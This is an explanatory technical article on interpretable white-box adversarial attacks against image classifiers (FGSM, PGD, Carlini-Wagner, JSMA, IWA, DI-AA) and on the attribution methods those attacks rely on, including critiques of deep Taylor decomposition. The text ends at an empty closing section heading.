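# Interpretable white-box adversarial attacks on neural networks and what interpretability costs in attack strength

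## What is a white-box attack, and what would make one interpretable?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a method for changing an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice, and the label changes. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (how fast an output changes as each input value changes). A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) treats the white-box case as the worst one a defender has to face, which makes it the natural setting for testing a defence.

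Most white-box attacks use gradients and produce perturbations that look like faint static. A smaller group is also meant to be interpretable, a word used for several different properties. Distinguishing these properties requires some notation.

### Logits, perturbations and four ways to measure size

A neural network classifier with $C$ classes takes an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixel brightnesses of a grey-scale image. The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. An attack replaces $x$ with a new input $x'$, and the perturbation is $\delta = x' - x$. Each number in $x'$ must also stay between 0 and 1 for $x'$ to remain a valid image.

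Researchers commonly measure a perturbation's size in four ways. The L0 size is the number of values that change, the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L∞ size is the largest absolute change. Attacks that minimise L0 tend to produce sparse perturbations, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that perturbations grow denser from L0 towards L∞.

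A four-pixel image shows why the choice matters. Let the logit of class A be $4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, and let class B have a constant logit of 3.8. For the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4), A's logit is 4.8, so the classifier picks A. One attacker darkens only the first pixel, by 0.3, which lowers A's logit to 3.6. Another darkens all four pixels by 0.12, which lowers it to 3.72. Both attacks flip the label to B.

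| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel only, by 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All four pixels, by 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The one-pixel attack is smaller by L0 and L1, and the spread-out attack is smaller by L2 and L∞. The one-pixel attack is also much easier to describe. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and a perturbation that slightly raises or lowers each one has no short description.

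None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Even L0 sizes depend on how changes are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel as one change however many of its three channels change, while some other attacks count each channel separately, so the reported L0 size can differ by a factor of three for the same image.

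### Three gradient attacks

The simplest of the standard attacks is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, a number that grows as the network gives the true label $y$ less probability. The attack takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

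Every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This rule comes from reasoning about a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of each weight, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input does not. In the four-pixel classifier, the absolute weights add up to 9, so a change of 0.12 in each pixel moves the logit by 1.08.

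Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough for this to work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph.

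One big step relies on the gradient staying the same all the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

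where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step has left that set. For an L∞ budget the projection only has to clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of where it began. Mądry and his colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The restarts cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients never lead to, and they say so.

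Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a size and maximising the damage, their attack makes the size itself part of what it minimises:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

$$g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

In a targeted attack, $t$ is the class the attacker wants; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The term $g$ is positive while some other class has a higher logit than $t$ and reaches zero once $t$ matches the highest of the others. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far above the others the attacker wants $t$'s logit to be. The image hardly changes if the constant $c$ is too small, but if $c$ is too large, the search produces an error without keeping the change small. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. In the L2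 version, the distance term is squared.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $g$ and found a factor of three between the best and the worst in the quality of the resulting examples. Cross-entropy, the loss earlier work had suggested most often, came last. They tested the finished attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. The earlier attacks had failed because they were weak, and anyone proposing a new attack or defence has to worry about mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence.

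In a fixed-budget attack, such as PGD or the fast gradient sign method, the attacker sets a perturbation size and searches for an error within it. In a minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. On the four-pixel image, a fixed-budget attack with an L∞ budget of 0.10 fails, since A's logit only falls to 3.9, and one with a budget of 0.12 succeeds. A minimum-norm attack would find the threshold between them, $1/9$ or about 0.111. The threshold is 0.2 in L2, where the change is spread in proportion to the weights, and 0.25 in L1, where the entire change is on the first pixel.

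A minimum-norm attack therefore yields a distance $d(x)$ for every input, and the attack success rate at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with $d(x) \le \varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. Plotting it against $\varepsilon$ gives a curve, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a single point on the curve is a poor summary, because the curves of two models can cross. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used in a popular ranking of defences, reports such a point. Both the curve and the single point are upper bounds on robustness, because any perturbation an attack finds does exist, but a better attack might succeed where it failed.

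### Adversarial training and transfer

The most direct defence is to train the network on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a problem with two layers, in which the inner one is the attack and the outer one is ordinary training against it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had already made adversarial training practical with the fast gradient sign method, which cut their network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. TRADES, the variant that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses a loss with two terms. The first rewards the correct label on the clean image, and the second, with weight $1/\lambda$, penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and the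 attacked image. On CIFAR-10, raising that weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 84.9%. Because adversarially trained models are harder to attack, success on undefended networks alone is weak evidence of an attack's strength.

A perturbation transfers when it is made on one network and also fools another. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and examples made on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original. Because of transfer, an attacker without access to a network's internals can run a white-box attack on a stand-in and send the results to the real target.

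### Four senses of "interpretable"

An attack can be interpretable because a person can read its rule for choosing features. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) make this claim for *DI-AA*. They object that earlier white-box attacks followed the gradient and rarely took account of which features the network had learned. DI-AA begins with an attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. It ranks the features by score and adds them one at a time to the set it may change, taking a few gradient steps after each addition, until the label changes. An older, related attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, searches through pairs of pixels. According to Carlini and Wagner, at each step it picks the pair that best combines raising the target's logit with lowering the others.

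Both rules are easy to state, but that is a low bar. In DI-AA the map decides only which pixels may move, and the gradient still decides how they move. Gradients are themselves a common kind of explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that if one approximates a network near $x_0$ by a straight line,

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^\top (x - x_0)$$

then the large entries of $w_c$ mark the features that matter most to class $c$, and stepping along $-w_c$ is the most effective small change against that class. (In their notation $f_c$ is a probability.) With the usual cross-entropy loss, the fast gradient sign method follows the sign of that same vector. If displaying an importance score were enough, the plainest gradient attack of all would count as interpretable. A claim of this kind needs a control: the same attack, with the same number of unlocked features, but with the features ranked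 at random or by the raw gradient. Only if the attribution map beats those rankings has it told the attacker something useful about the network.

A different claim concerns where the perturbation lies. The attack may change only a handful of pixels, or only a region such as an animal's ear, so that a person can see at once what has changed. The one-pixel attack on the toy image is interpretable in this way. Changing only a few pixels is not always enough, though. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) points out that enforcing sparsity on images can leave isolated pixels and implausible artefacts, and calls for changes that follow the structure of the data instead. Evidence for a confined perturbation starts with its support, the set of values it changes. We can measure how many values there are, whether they are grouped together, and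 how well they line up with the parts of an object that people recognise. To show that these locations also matter to the network, we have to rerun the attack without letting it change them. If it does just as well elsewhere, it did not depend on those locations.

Some attacks change something people can name. The cleanest setting for this is a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first estimates a list of human-labelled concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then picks the class from those estimates alone. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) studies attacks on this concept layer. The layer usually has far fewer than 500 dimensions, and an attacker can see which concept to push from the derivative of each logit with respect to each concept. The attacker can then report that the label changed because the estimate for "striped" went down and the one for "yellow"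 went up.

Evidence that an attack is interpretable has to come partly from people. Several people, working separately, should name the same concept when they describe the change the attack makes. That change should also shift the model's score for that concept while leaving the scores for related concepts roughly the same. The attack also has to produce an actual input, because editing the concept scores inside the model doesn't show that any small change to a photograph would produce those scores.

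The last sense has nothing to do with how the perturbation looks. An attack is interpretable in this sense if someone can predict its direction from the network's internals before running it. The best-developed version rests on superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles, so that activating one partly activates others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) derived the strongest L2 attack on each feature of a small network from its weight matrix, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a formula for a two-layer linear network. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads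 classes $j$ and $k$, the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from $j$ towards $k$ satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

They then ran PGD and found that the cosine similarity between its perturbations and the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, against roughly zero for random directions. This sense requires a prediction made in advance, a search that does not use it and a random baseline, and the experiment has all three. But it is an easy test. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows a closely related gradient, so the perturbations were almost certain to be similar. Networks with nonlinear layers are a harder test.

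These properties do not always occur together, since the cause of an error can be fully understood while the perturbation remains unreadable to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The fast gradient sign method is exact for this model, because the worst perturbation of a given L∞ size is provably the sign of the weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet a person looking at the perturbation would not readily see that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

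Conversely, an attack can be easy to read without explaining the network's error, and assuming that it does explain the error is the more tempting mistake. Suppose an attack puts a patch on a dog's ear and the network now classifies the image as a cat. This shows that changing the ear is enough to cause the error. It doesn't show whether the network was using the ear before the attack, whether the same patch would have worked on the grass behind the dog, or whether the patch worked through some texture unrelated to ears. Settling these questions takes further interventions, such as moving the patch or changing its texture while keeping its shape. Goodfellow and colleagues also noticed that adversarial training left their network with weights that were more localised and easier to interpret, so a perturbation's legibility may owe as much to the target network as to the attack method.

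### Attacks on explanations

Interpretable attacks are easy to confuse with attacks on explanations, which try to fool the explanation as well as the classifier, or instead of it. ADV², from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), adds a second term to the usual loss so that, within an L∞ budget, the attacker gets both a chosen wrong label and a chosen attribution map, usually one that resembles the clean image's map. AdvEdge, from *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022), does the same but concentrates the noise on edges inside the regions the map highlights, where people are less likely to notice it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to time series. The attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) changes the explanation but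 keeps the prediction the same, by blending in the most important pixels of an image from the runner-up class. It needs only the model's predictions and explanations. None of these attacks has to be interpretable in any of the four senses, and most are designed to avoid notice. But they weaken the evidence that attribution maps can provide for interpretable attacks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of ADV² partly to a gap between the classifier and the explanation method, which captures only part of what the classifier does. If a map can look reasonable while the prediction is wrong, its looking reasonable cannot by itself show that an attack built on it has found the features the network uses.

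## How do attacks use attribution maps to choose what to change?

An attack guided by an attribution map must choose which input values to change and how far to move each one. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses the map to choose the values and a fixed rule to set how far they move. IWA and DI-AA, two attacks from 2021, use the map to set the order in which features become available to change, then use ordinary gradient steps to change them.

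The maps also measure different things. JSMA's map estimates the effect of changing a pixel, while the maps in IWA and DI-AA estimate how much each pixel contributed to the label the network gave. A pixel with a large contribution is not always a good pixel to attack, as an example with a single artificial neuron can show.

### JSMA: a map made for attacking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ of every class output with respect to every input value. For a target class $t$ they turn it into an "adversarial saliency map":

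$$S(x,t)_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it would raise the target class's output and lower the combined output of all other classes. Reversing both conditions gives a map of pixels to darken.

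Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds up the derivatives of two pixels and scores the pair. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum over the other classes of 0.1, so it narrowly fails. Another pixel, with values of −0.5 and −6, also fails. Added together, the values are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 26.55. Searching over pairs takes a long time because a 28-by-28 MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image, counted as 3,072 separate values, has about 4.7 million.

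In each round, JSMA computes the derivatives, finds the best pair of pixels, sets both to full brightness and removes them from the search, so it never undoes a change. It then repeats the process on the altered image. The attack stops when the network outputs the target class or when it reaches its limit, which Papernot and colleagues set at 14.5% of the pixels, or 56 rounds. In 270,000 attempts on MNIST, it reached the target 97.1% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

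Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives from the layer just before the softmax, because the softmax produces extreme values. Using this layer's outputs, the logits, also gives the map information about the rival classes that the target's gradient lacks. With probabilities, which add up to one, the other classes' derivatives would add up to minus the target's derivative, and the map would reduce to the square of the target's derivative.

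Two of their experiments suggest that the map captures something real about the network. When they started the attack from a completely black image, the pixels it lit up formed recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. They also counted the map's positive entries before the attack began. Pairs of classes with few positive entries tended to be those on which the attack later had to change more pixels or failed more often. Predicting an attack's difficulty is a stronger test of a map than looking convincing. Still, the map is built entirely from gradients, so it measures sensitivity and isn't meant to explain the original prediction.

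### IWA: ranking features by integrated gradients

The gradient at a single point can be a poor guide to what produced an output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the most common nonlinearity in image networks. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and so must be responsible for the output.

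Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average gradient is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire output. This illustrates a general property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

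Before DI-AA, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IWA*, had already used integrated gradients to choose the features an attack may change. They replace the integral with a sum over $S$ equally spaced points and apply it to $Z_y$, the logit of the true class $y$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial Z_y\left(x' + \frac{s}{S}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

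They argue that the plain gradient is imprecise and leads to unnecessary changes. As evidence, they show both maps for a handwritten 4, where integrated gradients trace the edges in finer detail. But finer detail doesn't establish that these are better pixels to attack. The flat function above suggests that the plain gradient is the better guide for small changes. At $x=2$, lowering $x$ by 0.1 does nothing, so the zero gradient is accurate for an attacker who can make only small changes. Integrated gradients become useful when the attacker can move a feature most of the way to the baseline, so they suit attacks that make large changes to a few features better than attacks that make tiny changes to all of them.

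IWA comes in two versions. In the first, IFPA, the attacker fixes the number of features in advance. The attack picks the features with the highest integrated gradients, locks the rest, and takes repeated steps with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise

$$Z_y(x') + c \cdot \|x' - x\|_p$$

where $x'$ is now the attacked image and $p$ is 1 or 2. The L1 size has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no derivative, so for $p=1$ the method uses a "proximal" operation that shrinks each value by a set amount and turns the smallest ones into exact zeros.

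The number of features IFPA needs varies widely. On NSL-KDD, a set of network-traffic records with 122 features each, it succeeded on more than 90% of records by changing ten features. On CIFAR-10, with the L2 penalty, it needed more than 190 of the 3,072 values to exceed 90%. The other version, IUA, doesn't need the number chosen in advance. It starts with only the top-ranked feature, runs a batch of steps, adds the next feature if the label has not changed, and continues until the attack succeeds or no features remain.

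Perturbing the feature that contributes most to a prediction does not necessarily change the prediction, though Wang and colleagues call it intuitive that it must. The effect depends on the size and direction of the change, and changing a feature that contributed nothing may still alter the prediction a lot.

### DI-AA: the same loop with a different map

DI-AA, which appeared in the journal *Information Sciences* in 2022, keeps IUA's loop and replaces integrated gradients with a deep Taylor decomposition, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. The objective is nearly the same as before:

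$$\min_{x'} \; Z_y(x') + c \cdot \|x' - x\|_2$$

For a targeted attack, the first term becomes $-Z_t(x')$, so that the target's logit goes up. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Compute the deep Taylor map for the true class on the clean image, once, and sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Create a mask $m$ with a zero for every feature.
3. Unlock the next feature in the list by setting its entry in the mask to one.
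4. Take up to $T$ steps of the form $x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(x' - \varepsilon \, g \odot m)$. Here $g$ is the gradient of the objective at the current image, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and clipping keeps each value between 0 and 1. Stop as soon as the label changes.
5. If the label is still correct after $T$ steps, go back to step 3.

For images, Wang and colleagues settled on 21 steps of rate 0.0032 for MNIST and 17 steps of rate 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

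Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, DI-AA keeps $c$ fixed for every image and lowers the true class's logit without comparing it with the others. Lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change the prediction, so a step that does this counts as progress in DI-AA even though it brings the image no closer to a wrong label.

The map sets only the order in which the attack unlocks features, but that order can indirectly affect how much each feature changes, because features stay unlocked. After 100 rounds of 21 steps, the top-ranked pixel has had 2,100 chances to move and the newest only 21. If the map ranks a useless pixel first, the gradient there will be close to zero, so the pixel will hardly move and the attack will waste one round. A bad map thus slows the attack and adds a few extra pixels, but seldom makes it fail. The number of features unlocked and the number of gradient steps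 would therefore be better measures of the map's quality than the success rate.

The map can also become outdated as the image changes. JSMA recomputes its scores after every change, but DI-AA keeps using a ranking made for the clean image, even after hundreds of steps. DI-AA's gradients are always up to date, which is another reason the gradient accounts for most of the attack's effect.

### How deep Taylor decomposition assigns scores

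Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, begin with a simple idea. To explain why a function $f$ gives a positive output for an image $x$, find a similar image $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero, called a root point. Then share out the difference among the pixels with a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$R_i = \left. \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|_{\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

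Finding a good root for a whole network is hard, so they do it neuron by neuron. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, layer after layer, until it reaches the pixels. Different ways of choosing the root produce different rules for the handover. For hidden layers, whose inputs are never negative, Montavon and colleagues use the $z^+$ rule:

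$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise. Each neuron distributes its relevance among the inputs that increased its activation, in proportion to how much each one increased it. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule is for pixels, whose values are bounded, and the $w^2$ rule is for unbounded inputs.

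One ReLU unit with three inputs is enough to compare the methods. With inputs (0.5, 1, 0.5), weights (2, 1, −1) and no bias, its output is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | −1 | – |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Deep Taylor, $z^+$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Deep Taylor, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ with limits 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
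| Deep Taylor, $w^2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The unit stays active from the zero baseline to the input, so the gradient is constant and each input's integrated gradient is its weight times its value. Under the $z^+$ rule, the positive contributions are 1 and 1, so the rule splits the 1.5 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The rule finds its root point by shrinking $x_1$ and $x_2$ in proportion until the output reaches zero, at (0.125, 0.25, 0.5). $x_3$ gets no score because the rule doesn't change it.

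Raising $x_3$ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, just as lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 does, so an attacker could use either. The $z^+$ rule still ranks $x_3$ last, tied with any input that has no connection to the unit. Integrated gradients give $x_3$ a negative value, which reflects its effect, but IWA sorts from largest to smallest and so puts negative values last. If we added a fourth input with a weight of zero, IWA would unlock it before $x_3$, even though changing it would not affect the output. Sorting by absolute value would fix this.

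Black pixels also always score zero under the $z^+$ rule, and under integrated gradients with a black baseline, however much brightening them would harm the classification. JSMA succeeded far more often by brightening pixels than by darkening them, and most of an MNIST image is black background. A map with a blank background is a sensible explanation of why the network classified an image as a 2, but it may be a poor guide to which pixels an attacker should change to make the network classify it as a 7.

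The other two rules are closer to what an attack needs, at least for a single unit. When inputs are limited to between 0 and 1, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ score is proportional to the largest drop in the unit's weighted sum that one input can cause by moving to a limit. That drop is 1 for lowering $x_1$ to zero, 1 for lowering $x_2$ to zero and 0.5 for raising $x_3$ to one. This ranking suits an attack that makes big changes to few pixels. The $w^2$ rule ranks inputs by the square of the gradient, which suits small changes. The choice of rule therefore matters as much as the choice of deep Taylor over another method, but Wang and colleagues do not name the rule that DI-AA uses, writing only that the root point "is not specified practically".

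The $z^+$ scores also depend on how the network computes its output. Let $h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_3)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_3 - 2x_1)$, pass $x_2$ through unchanged, and let the output be $\max(0, h_1 - h_2 + x_2)$. Since $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $2x_1 - x_3$, this small network gives the same output as the single unit for every input. Yet its $z^+$ map is (0.5, 1, 0), so $x_2$ now ranks above $x_1$. The integrated gradients do not change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, argue that any attribution method should have it, and show that layer-wise relevance propagation, the family that includes the $z^+$ rule, does not. Dependence on the implementation is hard to justify in an attack, because whether a perturbation works depends only on the network's outputs and not on how its layers compute them.

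### Is deep Taylor better than integrated gradients?

Wang and colleagues make three complaints about integrated gradients and offer deep Taylor as the answer to each.

One complaint is that the attributions do not add up to the network's output, which they call non-conservativeness. This conflicts with completeness, the property that integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the worked unit, they add up to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the sum is close to the output itself. Critics have found counterexamples to their claim that integrated gradients are the only method with certain properties, but these critics do not dispute completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023)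 uses it as one of the axioms that single the method out. A narrower version of the complaint holds, because IWA works with logits, the logit of a black image need not be zero, and a sum over a finite number of points is only approximate. But DI-AA uses only the order of the features from the map, and multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change that order, so the total is irrelevant to the attack.

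Another valid complaint is that the result depends on the baseline. Deep Taylor has the same weakness, though less visibly, because every neuron needs a root point, which is also a reference input. The last three rows of the table differ only in the choice of root. Wang and colleagues also object that integrated gradients give nonzero scores to the background in their example, a handwritten 2. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel compared with a black baseline scores exactly zero. The scores they saw most likely came from a baseline of another shade.

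The remaining objection to integrated gradients is that they take more computation. They need between 20 and 300 gradient computations for each image, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, while deep Taylor needs one forward and one backward pass. This difference is small compared with the loop that follows, where unlocking 100 features at 21 steps each takes 2,100 gradient computations.

Wang and colleagues also consider it an advantage that deep Taylor scores are never negative. Montavon and colleagues caution that this property amounts to assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence. An attacker, however, would want to strengthen evidence against the true class. Montavon and colleagues also point out that a map can be positive and add up to the output without being meaningful. For example, it could spread the output evenly over all pixels or assign all of it to the first pixel.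 Their proofs that the rules have these properties cover networks with a single layer of ReLU units and no positive biases.

### Maps that barely depend on the class

The $z^+$ rule has a more serious problem in deep networks. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. If replacing some of a network's weights with random numbers changes its outputs, the attribution map should change too. Most of the tested methods that pass modified scores backwards, including deep Taylor decomposition, produced almost the same map even when the last layers were randomised.

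They also explain why. Passing relevance down one layer with the $z^+$ rule amounts to multiplying by a matrix with no negative entries, and passing it through the whole network amounts to multiplying by a chain of them. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the matrix is

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first neuron at the top, one layer down it splits into (0.6, 0.4). After two layers it is (0.52, 0.48), and after three it is (0.504, 0.496). If it all starts on the second neuron instead, three layers give (0.496, 0.504). The two starting points could stand for "cat" and "dog", and after three layers their maps are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by it gives $c$ times a number:

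$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The later layers can then change only the map's overall scale, and the usual rescaling for display removes even that. Negative entries can prevent the collapse. Plain gradients and integrated gradients have them and avoid it, as does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores mix.

The collapse happens quickly in real networks. On the image classifier VGG-16, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable. Sixt and colleagues also replaced the relevance at the top of a network with random vectors and measured how similar the results became as they were propagated down through it. Even in a network with only four convolutional and two dense layers, the median cosine similarity for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. DI-AA's MNIST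 network has the same number of layers of each type.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, then challenged the theory. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. In practice, the rules do not keep the root inside it. They tested a random three-layer network on 1,000 inputs and checked whether the gradient at the root matched the gradient at the input, as it must if both lie in one region. For a rule related to $z^+$, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, the root gave the same output as the input, so there was no difference in output to explain.

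Their main result puts the method in a dilemma. If the root points stay constant when the input moves slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

When the root point is zero and has no relevance, this is the gradient times the input. If the root points can vary with the input, the theory allows any map, because the points can be chosen to produce it.

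Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) defended the method after testing attribution methods on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. The $z^+$ maps highlighted the right objects particularly well, and they suggested that the collapse might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf, who discuss this study, trained a network of the same design to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Asking a different question changed the map, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer did not. They attribute this to the network's design, which feeds in the question midway, so the question affects the layers that the map still depends on. A map can therefore highlight the right object and still contain almost no information about the answer.

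As a repair, several researchers have applied a different rule in the final dense layers and kept $z^+$ for the convolutional ones. The maps then vary with the class, but only in coarse blocks, according to Sixt and Landgraf. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid, changing the class can brighten or dim each cell, but the pattern inside the cell stays fixed.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these maps represent the input information the network used, not scores of the inputs. This interpretation may justify using the maps as pictures, but not the way DI-AA uses them, because DI-AA sorts the entries as scores.

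### Does the map make DI-AA interpretable?

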